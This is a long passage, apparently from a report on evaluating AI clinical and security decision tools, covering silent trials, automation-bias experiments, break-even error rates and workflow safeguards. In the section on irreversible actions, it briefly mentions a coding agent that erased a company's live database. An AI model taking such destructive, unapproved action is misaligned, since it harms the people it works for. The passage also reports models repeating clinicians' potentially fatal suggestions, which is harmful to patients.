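The outcome chosen in step 4 can change how well a tool appears to perform. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 on one, 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and 0.85 on the third. A hospital that picked its definition after seeing these results could report whichever it preferred. They also checked for leaks by discarding scores generated after doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics, and the Sepsis-3 AUROC stayed about the same. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from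 before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they already suspect sepsis.

A good average can hide poor performance in some subgroups. About two-thirds of the visits in that trial ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the new Epic model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, without retraining it, for *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and 35% in those under 34. It also flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis.

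Alarm counts are easier to judge as a workload than as a percentage. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model at Mass General Brigham flagged 21% of visits, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. That is about 250 flagged patients a day, or nine per hospital in an eight-hour shift, one of whom has sepsis. A nurse could probably look at nine patients, but that figure counts each patient once, and a live system may sound repeatedly for the same person. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for every true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they counted by hourly reading. Muting the alarm for eight hours after it sounded, a common remedy, made performance worse, lowering the AUROC by hourly reading from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

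### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the trial ends without a single missed bleed. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n bleeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the tool misses none of n local bleeds, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its true miss rate at about 3/n. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1% after 300 bleeds with no misses, or about 10% after 30. One miss raises the limit to roughly 4.7/n, which is about 1.6% for 300 bleeds.

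The sample size for measuring how often the software misses a bleed is the number of scans that show one, not the total number of scans. If 3% of scans show a bleed, the hospital needs 10,000 scans to collect 300 bleeds. A security team with one attack per thousand alerts would need 300,000 alerts to collect as many attacks. A school will almost never see a real gun, so a silent trial of gun-detection software can measure false alarms but not misses. To measure misses, the school would need staged tests with replicas.

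The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. Three hundred scans from one machine are weak evidence of how the tool will perform on scans from another. In security, an attacker who finds a blind spot will deliberately make future cases unlike past ones.

### Replaying past cases, and what hidden output cannot reveal

Replaying old cases is a quicker way to collect 300 bleeds. The hospital takes them from its archive, runs the software over them in an afternoon and compares the results with what later happened to the patients. This is a good way to reject a bad tool with little effort. But a replay can give the tool information that it would not have had in time, because a blood result stamped 2 p.m. may not have reached the system until 4 p.m. The scanners may also have changed since, and the vendor may have trained the software on some of the same cases.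 The kidney model passed its test on past images and failed on live ones, so a tool that passes a replay still needs a silent trial. It is best to run one before the first deployment, because a live tool is hard to switch off. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic models silently, but the hospitals already depended on them for care. After a major update, the software needs testing again.

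Researchers conduct silent trials in widely different ways and have no formal guidelines for them, according to a review announced in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported measures of little clinical use, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals run too few silent trials and test too little in them, often leaving out local fairness and patients' views. Kwong and colleagues addressed both by comparing results by sex, ultrasound machine and postcode, and by surveying families about the use of AI in their care.

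Replays and silent trials cannot show how people will behave once they see the output. If the hidden software flags eight of ten bleeds that radiologists missed, the hospital cannot assume that the software would have saved eight patients, because the radiologists might have dismissed some of the flags. They might also have missed bleeds they found unaided if the software had marked those scans normal. Dutta and colleagues likewise warn that good results in a silent trial do not necessarily mean better care. They know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after alerts began, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were newly alert to sepsis may have recorded more of the mild cases.

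## Testing how people respond when the tool is wrong

To estimate the next term in the loss formula, the chance that an operator accepts a wrong output, evaluators have to show operators wrong outputs and count how often they accept them. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten mammogram readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 cases alone, then six weeks later judged the same cases with prompts from a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the tool and 39% with it. A hospital that relied on unaided performance would have expected the median reader to miss 29% of these cancers, rather than the 61% missed with the tool.

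### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The same readers coped much better with false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 21% when reading alone and 39% with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these images. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the tool, even though the tool had marked it with three prompts. The prompts had suspicion scores of 35% or less, and these low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried.

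Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should set their thresholds to avoid misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But every reader worked unaided first, and may have become more reluctant to call anyone back by the second round. That alone would have led them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. A group that read the cases twice without the tool would have shown whether this happened. The eye-tracking offers some support for automation bias, since readers' eyes rested slightly less often on the missed cancers when the tool was on (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47). Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

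The best-known experiment of this kind produced a larger drop. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a breast image looks. The screen showed a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

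| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested radiologists without AI. The 60-point gap in the top row therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and the experiment cannot separate them. The last row is based on only five people. An answer counted as correct only if the radiologist chose the exact category, and some of the mistakes may not have changed what happened to the patient.

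The very experienced radiologists still lost 37 points, which suggests that seniority protects only partly, but a more recent study found that it protected almost completely. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth or fifth year did so in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

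The results most likely differed because these errors were easier to spot. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images, and the wrong estimates were typically 41 percentage points away from the right ones. A senior resident could compare the number with the text and see that it was clearly wrong, whereas the radiologists in the 2023 experiment had to judge the image again for themselves. Neither study provides much evidence about how a fifth-year resident would respond to a plausible wrong number on a difficult scan.

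Some researchers suspect that automation bias is partly a product of artificial experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence, and four others found none. This is a good reason not to assume that results from online workers apply in a hospital. But Taib and colleagues found the bias when they tested experienced readers on their own task with a real product, so professional skill does not rule it out.

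### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

A tool's errors are harder to spot when a doctor has to weigh the history, blood tests and X-ray together to work out why a patient cannot breathe than when a radiologist can recheck an image. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on this kind of diagnosis. Each clinician read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

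Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, in the form of a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap reduced the loss of diagnostic accuracy caused by biased models by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), even though it could show that a model was relying on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. To detect the bias from the heatmap, a clinician had to recognise low bone density as a sign of age and suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut. Two-thirds of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's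 *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model that is now old. Half the physicians were given sound recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

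The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the drop on the three flawed ones was probably larger. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, which would further reduce the measured effect. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also used six cases, with 72 physicians trained in AI.

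Qazi and colleagues' result may reflect the effect of wrong information from any source on a diagnosis, rather than automation bias. Physicians might also have lost 14 points after reading a persuasive wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note.

To separate the two explanations, the trial needed a group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but presented as a human colleague's opinion. If that group had done equally badly, the AI label would have made no difference. If physicians who thought the advice came from ChatGPT had done worse, the extra loss would have been automation bias. Another group with no advice would have shown how much of the 14-point gap came from sound advice helping the group that received it.

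One large experiment suggests that attitudes to AI matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as AI-generated. People with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions, which suggests that the source made a difference. Participants also corrected fewer when a correction took extra effort.

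The harm to the misdiagnosed patient is the same under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, warning them about AI in particular will do little, and a human second opinion that repeats the error will also mislead them.

### When operators ignore good advice

These experiments were all designed to detect over-reliance. The best-known evidence for under-reliance comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some physicians access to the language model GPT-4 and left others with conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

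The physicians therefore had access to a model that diagnosed much better than they did, and they gained almost nothing from it. Some probably saw the right answer and rejected it. Others may have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answer, which means they used the tool badly but did not under-rely on it as defined here. The model also had the advantage of a written case, for which somebody had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record.

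According to Medical Economics, a 2026 essay in JAMA goes further, arguing that wherever AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI together, so a supervising doctor could make care worse. But when neither the human nor the AI is clearly better, the two together can outperform either alone. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found this for two security tasks. It measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught.

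| | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Spotting network intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

When detecting intrusions, the model never raised a false alarm but missed half the attacks. People caught more attacks but also raised false alarms, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Today's models are far stronger than the ones in either study, so there are probably more tasks on which a human adds little accuracy. A deployer can check whether this is true of their task by scoring the tool alone, the operators alone and the two together on the same local cases.

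### Security analysts and police officers

Tariq and colleagues also found that participants abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one in 3 phishing cases and 5 intrusion cases. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 8 phishing cases and 6 intrusion cases. Under-reliance was at least as common as over-reliance, though these counts are small. In the phishing task, confident wording made the odds of participants following the advice almost five times as high. None of the 24 people in the intrusion task was a professional security analyst.

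Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students working unaided with 10 who could use any language model. The models helped with easy tasks. For example, 88% of the students with a model recognised that an email was legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided students. On the hardest tasks, some students with a model made mistakes that the researchers attribute to its guidance. These students recommended redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies) against stealthy long-term intruders, although spare copies do little to stop an intruder from quietly reading files.

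The researchers call these sessions exploratory focus groups, and the results are only exploratory. The researchers did not plant wrong advice or record what the students thought before they consulted the model, so they could not measure how often a student gave up a correct answer. Students with a model also gave more similar answers to one another, which may be the more useful finding for a SOC because analysts who consult the same model may all miss the same attack.

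There is little evidence on working analysts and police officers. SecurityBrief UK describes a ten-month observation of security analysts who used ChatGPT at work. The analysts asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of their requests, and mostly sought evidence or context. This is encouraging, but wrong evidence can also mislead analysts, and the observation cannot show how often that happened because it had no known errors to track.

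For uniformed services, the closest evidence comes from army cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on an identification task with AI advice. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Cadets working at a screen are a poor substitute for police officers responding to a report of a gun, so police forces and security operations centers have even more reason than hospitals to run their own tests.

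### Running the test locally

A local test needs cases with known answers and seeded errors, which are wrong outputs planted to see whether operators catch them. The best source of seeded errors is the silent trial. If the scan software's real misses were mostly thin bleeds, the seeded errors should be mostly thin bleeds marked normal. Absurd errors are easy to catch and will make the operators look better than they are. Archived cases are safest because no patient depends on the answer.

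The frequency of errors is harder to get right. Collecting 50 wrong outputs from a tool that errs 5% of the time takes 1,000 readings. Planting errors in 10% of the cases cuts that to 500, but readers who keep finding mistakes will grow suspicious, and the test may then underestimate over-reliance. It helps to begin with a run of correct outputs, as the 2023 mammography experiment did, because operators will have seen many of those before they meet a real error. Readers should know that some outputs in the test may be wrong, but not which ones or how many.

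Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made two versions of every case, one with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and gave each resident only one version of each case. This design is worth copying because it prevents wrong advice from looking worse merely because it came with harder cases.

The test should also record what operators think before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed did this by asking for a decision, showing the advice and then allowing a change. However, committing to an answer first may make people more careful. If the live software shows its output immediately, it is better to collect the unaided judgements in a separate session some weeks apart, with half the operators doing the unaided session first.

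Suppose 25 radiologists each read 20 scans, two of them with a seeded error. That gives 500 readings, which might turn out as follows.

| First judgement | Advice | Readings | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The radiologists gave wrong answers in 20 of the 50 readings with wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 40%. They also gave wrong answers in 36 of the 450 readings with right advice, an under-reliance rate of 8%. The report needs to list the two rates separately because a single accuracy figure (88.8% here) would hide a problem with either. The radiologists had already made ten of the 20 accepted errors on their own, so the tool failed to correct those ten but did not cause them.

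Two further measures cover only the readings in which the radiologist and the tool disagreed. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that the radiologist corrected after receiving correct advice, here 54 of 90, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that the radiologist kept after receiving wrong advice, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Tariq and colleagues' counts give a relative AI reliance of 64% for phishing (14 of 22) and 70% for intrusions (14 of 20).

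For numerical estimates, such as the share of tumour cells in a sample, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. People generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk moved 54%. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the pathologist's first estimate did. The weight doesn't measure the quality of the advice, so it too needs to be calculated separately for correct and incorrect advice.

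Asking operators which output they would adopt is a weaker test. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank answers from three AI systems and counted over-reliance whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first. If all three answers were wrong, this method would count over-reliance even for a physician who trusted none of them.

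The test should also score what operators do next. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. In the study of residents, wrong estimates lowered accuracy by 11 points for the BI-RADS category and by 17 points for the recommended next step. A hospital that scored only the category would have underestimated the damage. A school testing gun-detection software could show staff camera images of phones and umbrellas labelled as guns, give them only the few seconds they would have in a real alert, and record whether they call the police or look again.

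### How precise the answer is

With 50 seeded errors and 40% accepted, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points either way. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, and halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors.

That calculation treats the 50 answers as independent, but answers from the same reader tend to be alike because a reader who trusts the tool will tend to accept one error after another. This multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of seeded errors per reader and ρ measures how alike one reader's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different readers) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the margin is about 15 points with 25 readers and two errors each, and about 23 points with five readers and ten errors each. Recruiting more readers is therefore better than giving the same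 few people more cases.

### The break-even error rate

Accepting wrong advice is a cost, and a tool may still be worth having if its right advice helps enough. Let e be the tool's error rate, g the points of accuracy that operators gain from right advice, and l the points they lose from wrong advice, both compared with working alone. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − e) × g − e × l.

This is positive only when

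e < g / (g + l).

If operators' accuracy rises by 5 points when the tool is right (g = 5) and falls by 60 points when it is wrong (l = 60), the break-even error rate is 5/65, or 7.7%. Compared with working without the tool, operators would be 1.75 points more accurate overall if it were wrong 5% of the time, and 1.5 points less accurate if it were wrong 10% of the time.

In the local test above, right advice raised accuracy from 80% to 92%, so g is 12, and wrong advice lowered it from 80% to 60%, so l is 20. The break-even error rate is 12/32, or 37.5%, far above the 10% at which the hospital planted errors. The tool therefore did more good than harm in this test, even with 40% over-reliance.

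That verdict depends on treating all mistakes as equally harmful. If the tool mostly prevents false alarms but causes missed bleeds, and a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, then l must be multiplied by ten. The break-even error rate falls to 12 / (12 + 200), or 5.7%, so a tool that errs 10% of the time does more harm than good.

Published experiments rarely report both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. The 2023 mammography experiment gives only their sum, about 60 points for inexperienced readers. The break-even is 8% if those readers would have scored 75% unaided, but 25% if they would have scored 65%. Jabbour and colleagues did measure clinicians without AI. If we treat their standard model as right advice and their biased model as wrong advice, which is only roughly true, the break-even is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or 20%. Using the ends of their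 confidence intervals gives a range of 3% to 42%.

The break-even can also move once the tool is in use, because operators who rarely see an error may check less, which raises l. A more accurate tool may therefore help less than the formula predicts. The error rate also varies between patients. The scan software in the first section missed three in ten thin bleeds. Even if its overall error rate were only 4%, its error rate for patients with thin bleeds could be well above break-even.

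## Designing the work so that checking happens

A tool that does more harm than good in one role may be worth using in another. The scan software could show its result before the radiologist opens the images, or hide it until the radiologist has signed the report. The timing doesn't change the software's error rate, but it does change which errors affect the patient.

### Five roles for an AI

| Role | What the scan software does | Errors a person can still catch | Errors that become invisible |
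|---|---|---|---|
| Background checker | Compares its verdict with the radiologist's and raises a flag only if they differ | The radiologist's own misses, and the software's wrong flags | A bleed that both missed, because no flag appears |
| Second reader | Shows its verdict on every scan after the radiologist has reached one | Any error on which the two disagree | A bleed that both missed, which now looks like a confirmed normal |
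| Sorter of the queue | Moves suspicious scans up and others down, or drops those it calls normal | A normal scan moved to the top | A bleed that waits too long, or that nobody ever looks at |
| First reader | Shows its findings before the radiologist looks | A wrong finding that the radiologist checks against the image | A missing finding, if the radiologist checks only what the software mentions |
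| Actor without prior approval | Issues the report itself | A wrong report that someone questions in time | A wrong report that nobody questions, or harm that is complete before anyone looks |

When software wrongly screens out a case, nobody is left to notice the mistake. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a workflow in which no ophthalmologist sees an eye photograph that the software has called negative. The workflow found significantly fewer cases of two of the three diseases it covered. Setting the software to pass on more photographs caught some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease and added little reading. For age-related macular degeneration, it added much more reading and caught few of the missed cases.

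Software that only reorders the queue of scans is safer, because somebody eventually reads every scan. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notice cut it by 7.6%. But moving some scans up delays others, so a patient whose urgent scan is wrongly moved down waits longer than he would have without the software. A hospital can limit this delay by moving any scan that has waited an hour to the top of the queue, whatever its score.

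Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a "case allocation" model, in which AI may handle routine cases alone and radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones. If a person or software labels a scan showing a bleed as routine, no radiologist reads it, so the labelling needs at least as much testing as the AI's reading of scans.

### Judgement before advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes the operator think before accepting advice. Doctors were already using checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others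 saw the advice only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

| When the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Across all questions, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, these figures imply that it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right.

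Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and forcing steps helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate more friction than consumers. Even if they do, the added steps may not work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing steps can even worsen automation bias.

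In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no overall advantage in having clinicians judge a case before seeing an AI's advice. The 70 American clinicians scored 75% on written cases with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. Among clinicians who followed the instructions, judging first also took about a minute and a half longer per case. The AI alone did about as well as either group, so following it was usually right. The trial is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of judging first when advice is good than of how well it protects against bad advice.

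In the background-checker role, the person judges first and the AI gives advice only when it disagrees. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this role in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* by asking 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. The errors below are shares of all decisions.

| | AI verdict always shown | Judge first, AI shown only on disagreement |
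|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong AI verdict on the screen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no flag | – | 1.92% |
| Total errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

When people judged first, they agreed with a wrong AI more often (2.82% of decisions, up from 2.12%), counting the mistakes that were not flagged. The second row leaves those mistakes out, which is why it shows over-reliance falling by more than half. The total was lower because people accepted more correct advice, and the overall difference in accuracy was not significant. A background checker is therefore best at catching the operator's own slips, and it offers no protection when the operator and the AI make the same mistake.

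Having doctors judge first may also reduce people's aversion to diagnostic AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that this aversion disappeared when the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the output.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can show the operator where the tool's reasoning went wrong, but only if the operator reads it critically every time. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely do, and instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent. A wrong answer can come with an explanation as fluent as a right answer's, so the explanation may make both more persuasive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 medical studies, found that explanations can increase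 trust but may also lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations.

Many explanations also come from a separate, simpler model that approximates the original. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, since a perfect copy would be just as hard to understand as the original. They would rather have experts verify the outputs. This seems right for most operators, who need to know whether there is a bleed, not how the software works. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An arrow pointing to the suspected bleed meets that condition. But the software cannot point to a bleed it has missed, so a "normal" label is much harder to explain usefully.

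A confidence score is meant to direct the operator's attention to the doubtful cases. In the meal experiment, adding a score to the explanation worked no better than the explanation alone. Kokje and colleagues found that showing how similar the software judged two faces to be did not improve decisions either. A score can help only if it is accurate locally, so that about 90% of the verdicts marked 90% are right, and if the operator can act differently when the score is low.

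A model can also give a confident score for an image unlike those it was trained on. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 lay people a melanoma score for each skin image and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training cases. They describe one combination with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. If the display showed only the melanoma score, the model would look certain even though the image barely resembled its training cases.

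### The 2026 nudge trial

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026, is the most direct test of how a confidence display affects doctors. Seventy-two physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average confidence of three AI models in the recommendation.

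According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored all of the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016).

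This is encouraging for such a cheap measure, though the true gain could be very small. The two cues appeared together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The errors were also easier for the traffic light to flag than those in a hospital would be, because the researchers had planted them. A model can often recognise a mistake inserted into a recommendation, but it is less likely to flag one it would have made itself.

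The registration lists the three rating models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was the model whose advice the physicians were reading. The other two come from different companies, but models trained on much of the same medical literature may share its errors. Suppose each model endorses a wrong recommendation 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would endorse only 8 wrong recommendations in 1,000. If a shared error led all three to endorse 10% of wrong recommendations, and each model's overall rate were still 20%, they would all endorse about 101 in 1,000. The doctor would then see a green light on wrong advice, which is probably worse than seeing no light.

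Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If two models are 95% confident and the third is 50% confident, the average is 80%. With a benchmark accuracy of 75%, the light would be orange despite the third model's low confidence. Showing the lowest rating instead would reveal that low confidence but cause more false warnings. Before relying on such a display, a hospital should run it on the tool's real misses from the silent trial and count how many get a green light.

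### A check that is really independent

A second check can catch a shared error only if it draws on different evidence or reasoning. An AI that sees the doctor's opinion first may repeat it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the AI had seen them, and in 3% when it had not.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. Although they told the models to do their own analysis, 14 of the 21 configurations became significantly less likely to list the correct diagnosis. The models also repeated some of the clinician's harmful suggestions. GPT-4o, now an old model, repeated 78% of the suggestions experts had rated potentially fatal,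 while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. The simplest precaution is to record the AI's answer before it receives the clinician's.

Human checkers should also work without seeing earlier verdicts. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, expert reviewers found four high-risk mouth lesions that the AI had missed, but they may have overlooked others because they had seen the AI's output. A second radiologist should get the images and the patient's history without the AI's verdict or the first radiologist's. This requires a full extra reading, so a hospital may be able to do this only for patients in whom a miss would be especially harmful, such as those on blood thinners.

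### Deferral, delay and training

With deferral, the tool withholds its answer on uncertain cases and passes them to a person. Suppose the scan software is wrong on 500 of 10,000 scans and defers the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If those include 300 of the errors, its error rate on the other 9,000 falls from 5% to 2.2%. The radiologist can judge the deferred scans without seeing a wrong answer from the software, but has to read 1,000 difficult scans without help. The remaining 200 errors are on scans with higher confidence scores, which the radiologist may check less carefully because the software has already set aside the uncertain ones. Also deferring scans unlike those the software was trained on should catch some of these errors.

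An irreversible action needs a different safeguard, because spotting the error afterwards does no good. A delay gives people time to cancel, and dual approval requires a second person to agree. The second approval adds nothing if that person signs because the first did. Both safeguards can cause harm by holding up a correct, urgent order. Often the tool should take a reversible step immediately and hold back the irreversible one, for example by moving files to a locked folder instead of deleting them. The coding agent that erased a company's live database would have done little damage under that rule.

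Training is the easiest safeguard to buy, but it seems weak on its own. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did much worse with flawed advice despite having taken a 20-hour course. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Practice doesn't necessarily help either, since Ventura and colleagues found that people's trust did not become steadily better calibrated over 15 cases. A warning that the software misses three in ten thin bleeds gives radiologists something to look for, but they also need to practise on the software's real misses and learn the correct answer after each one.

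### The dispute over human review

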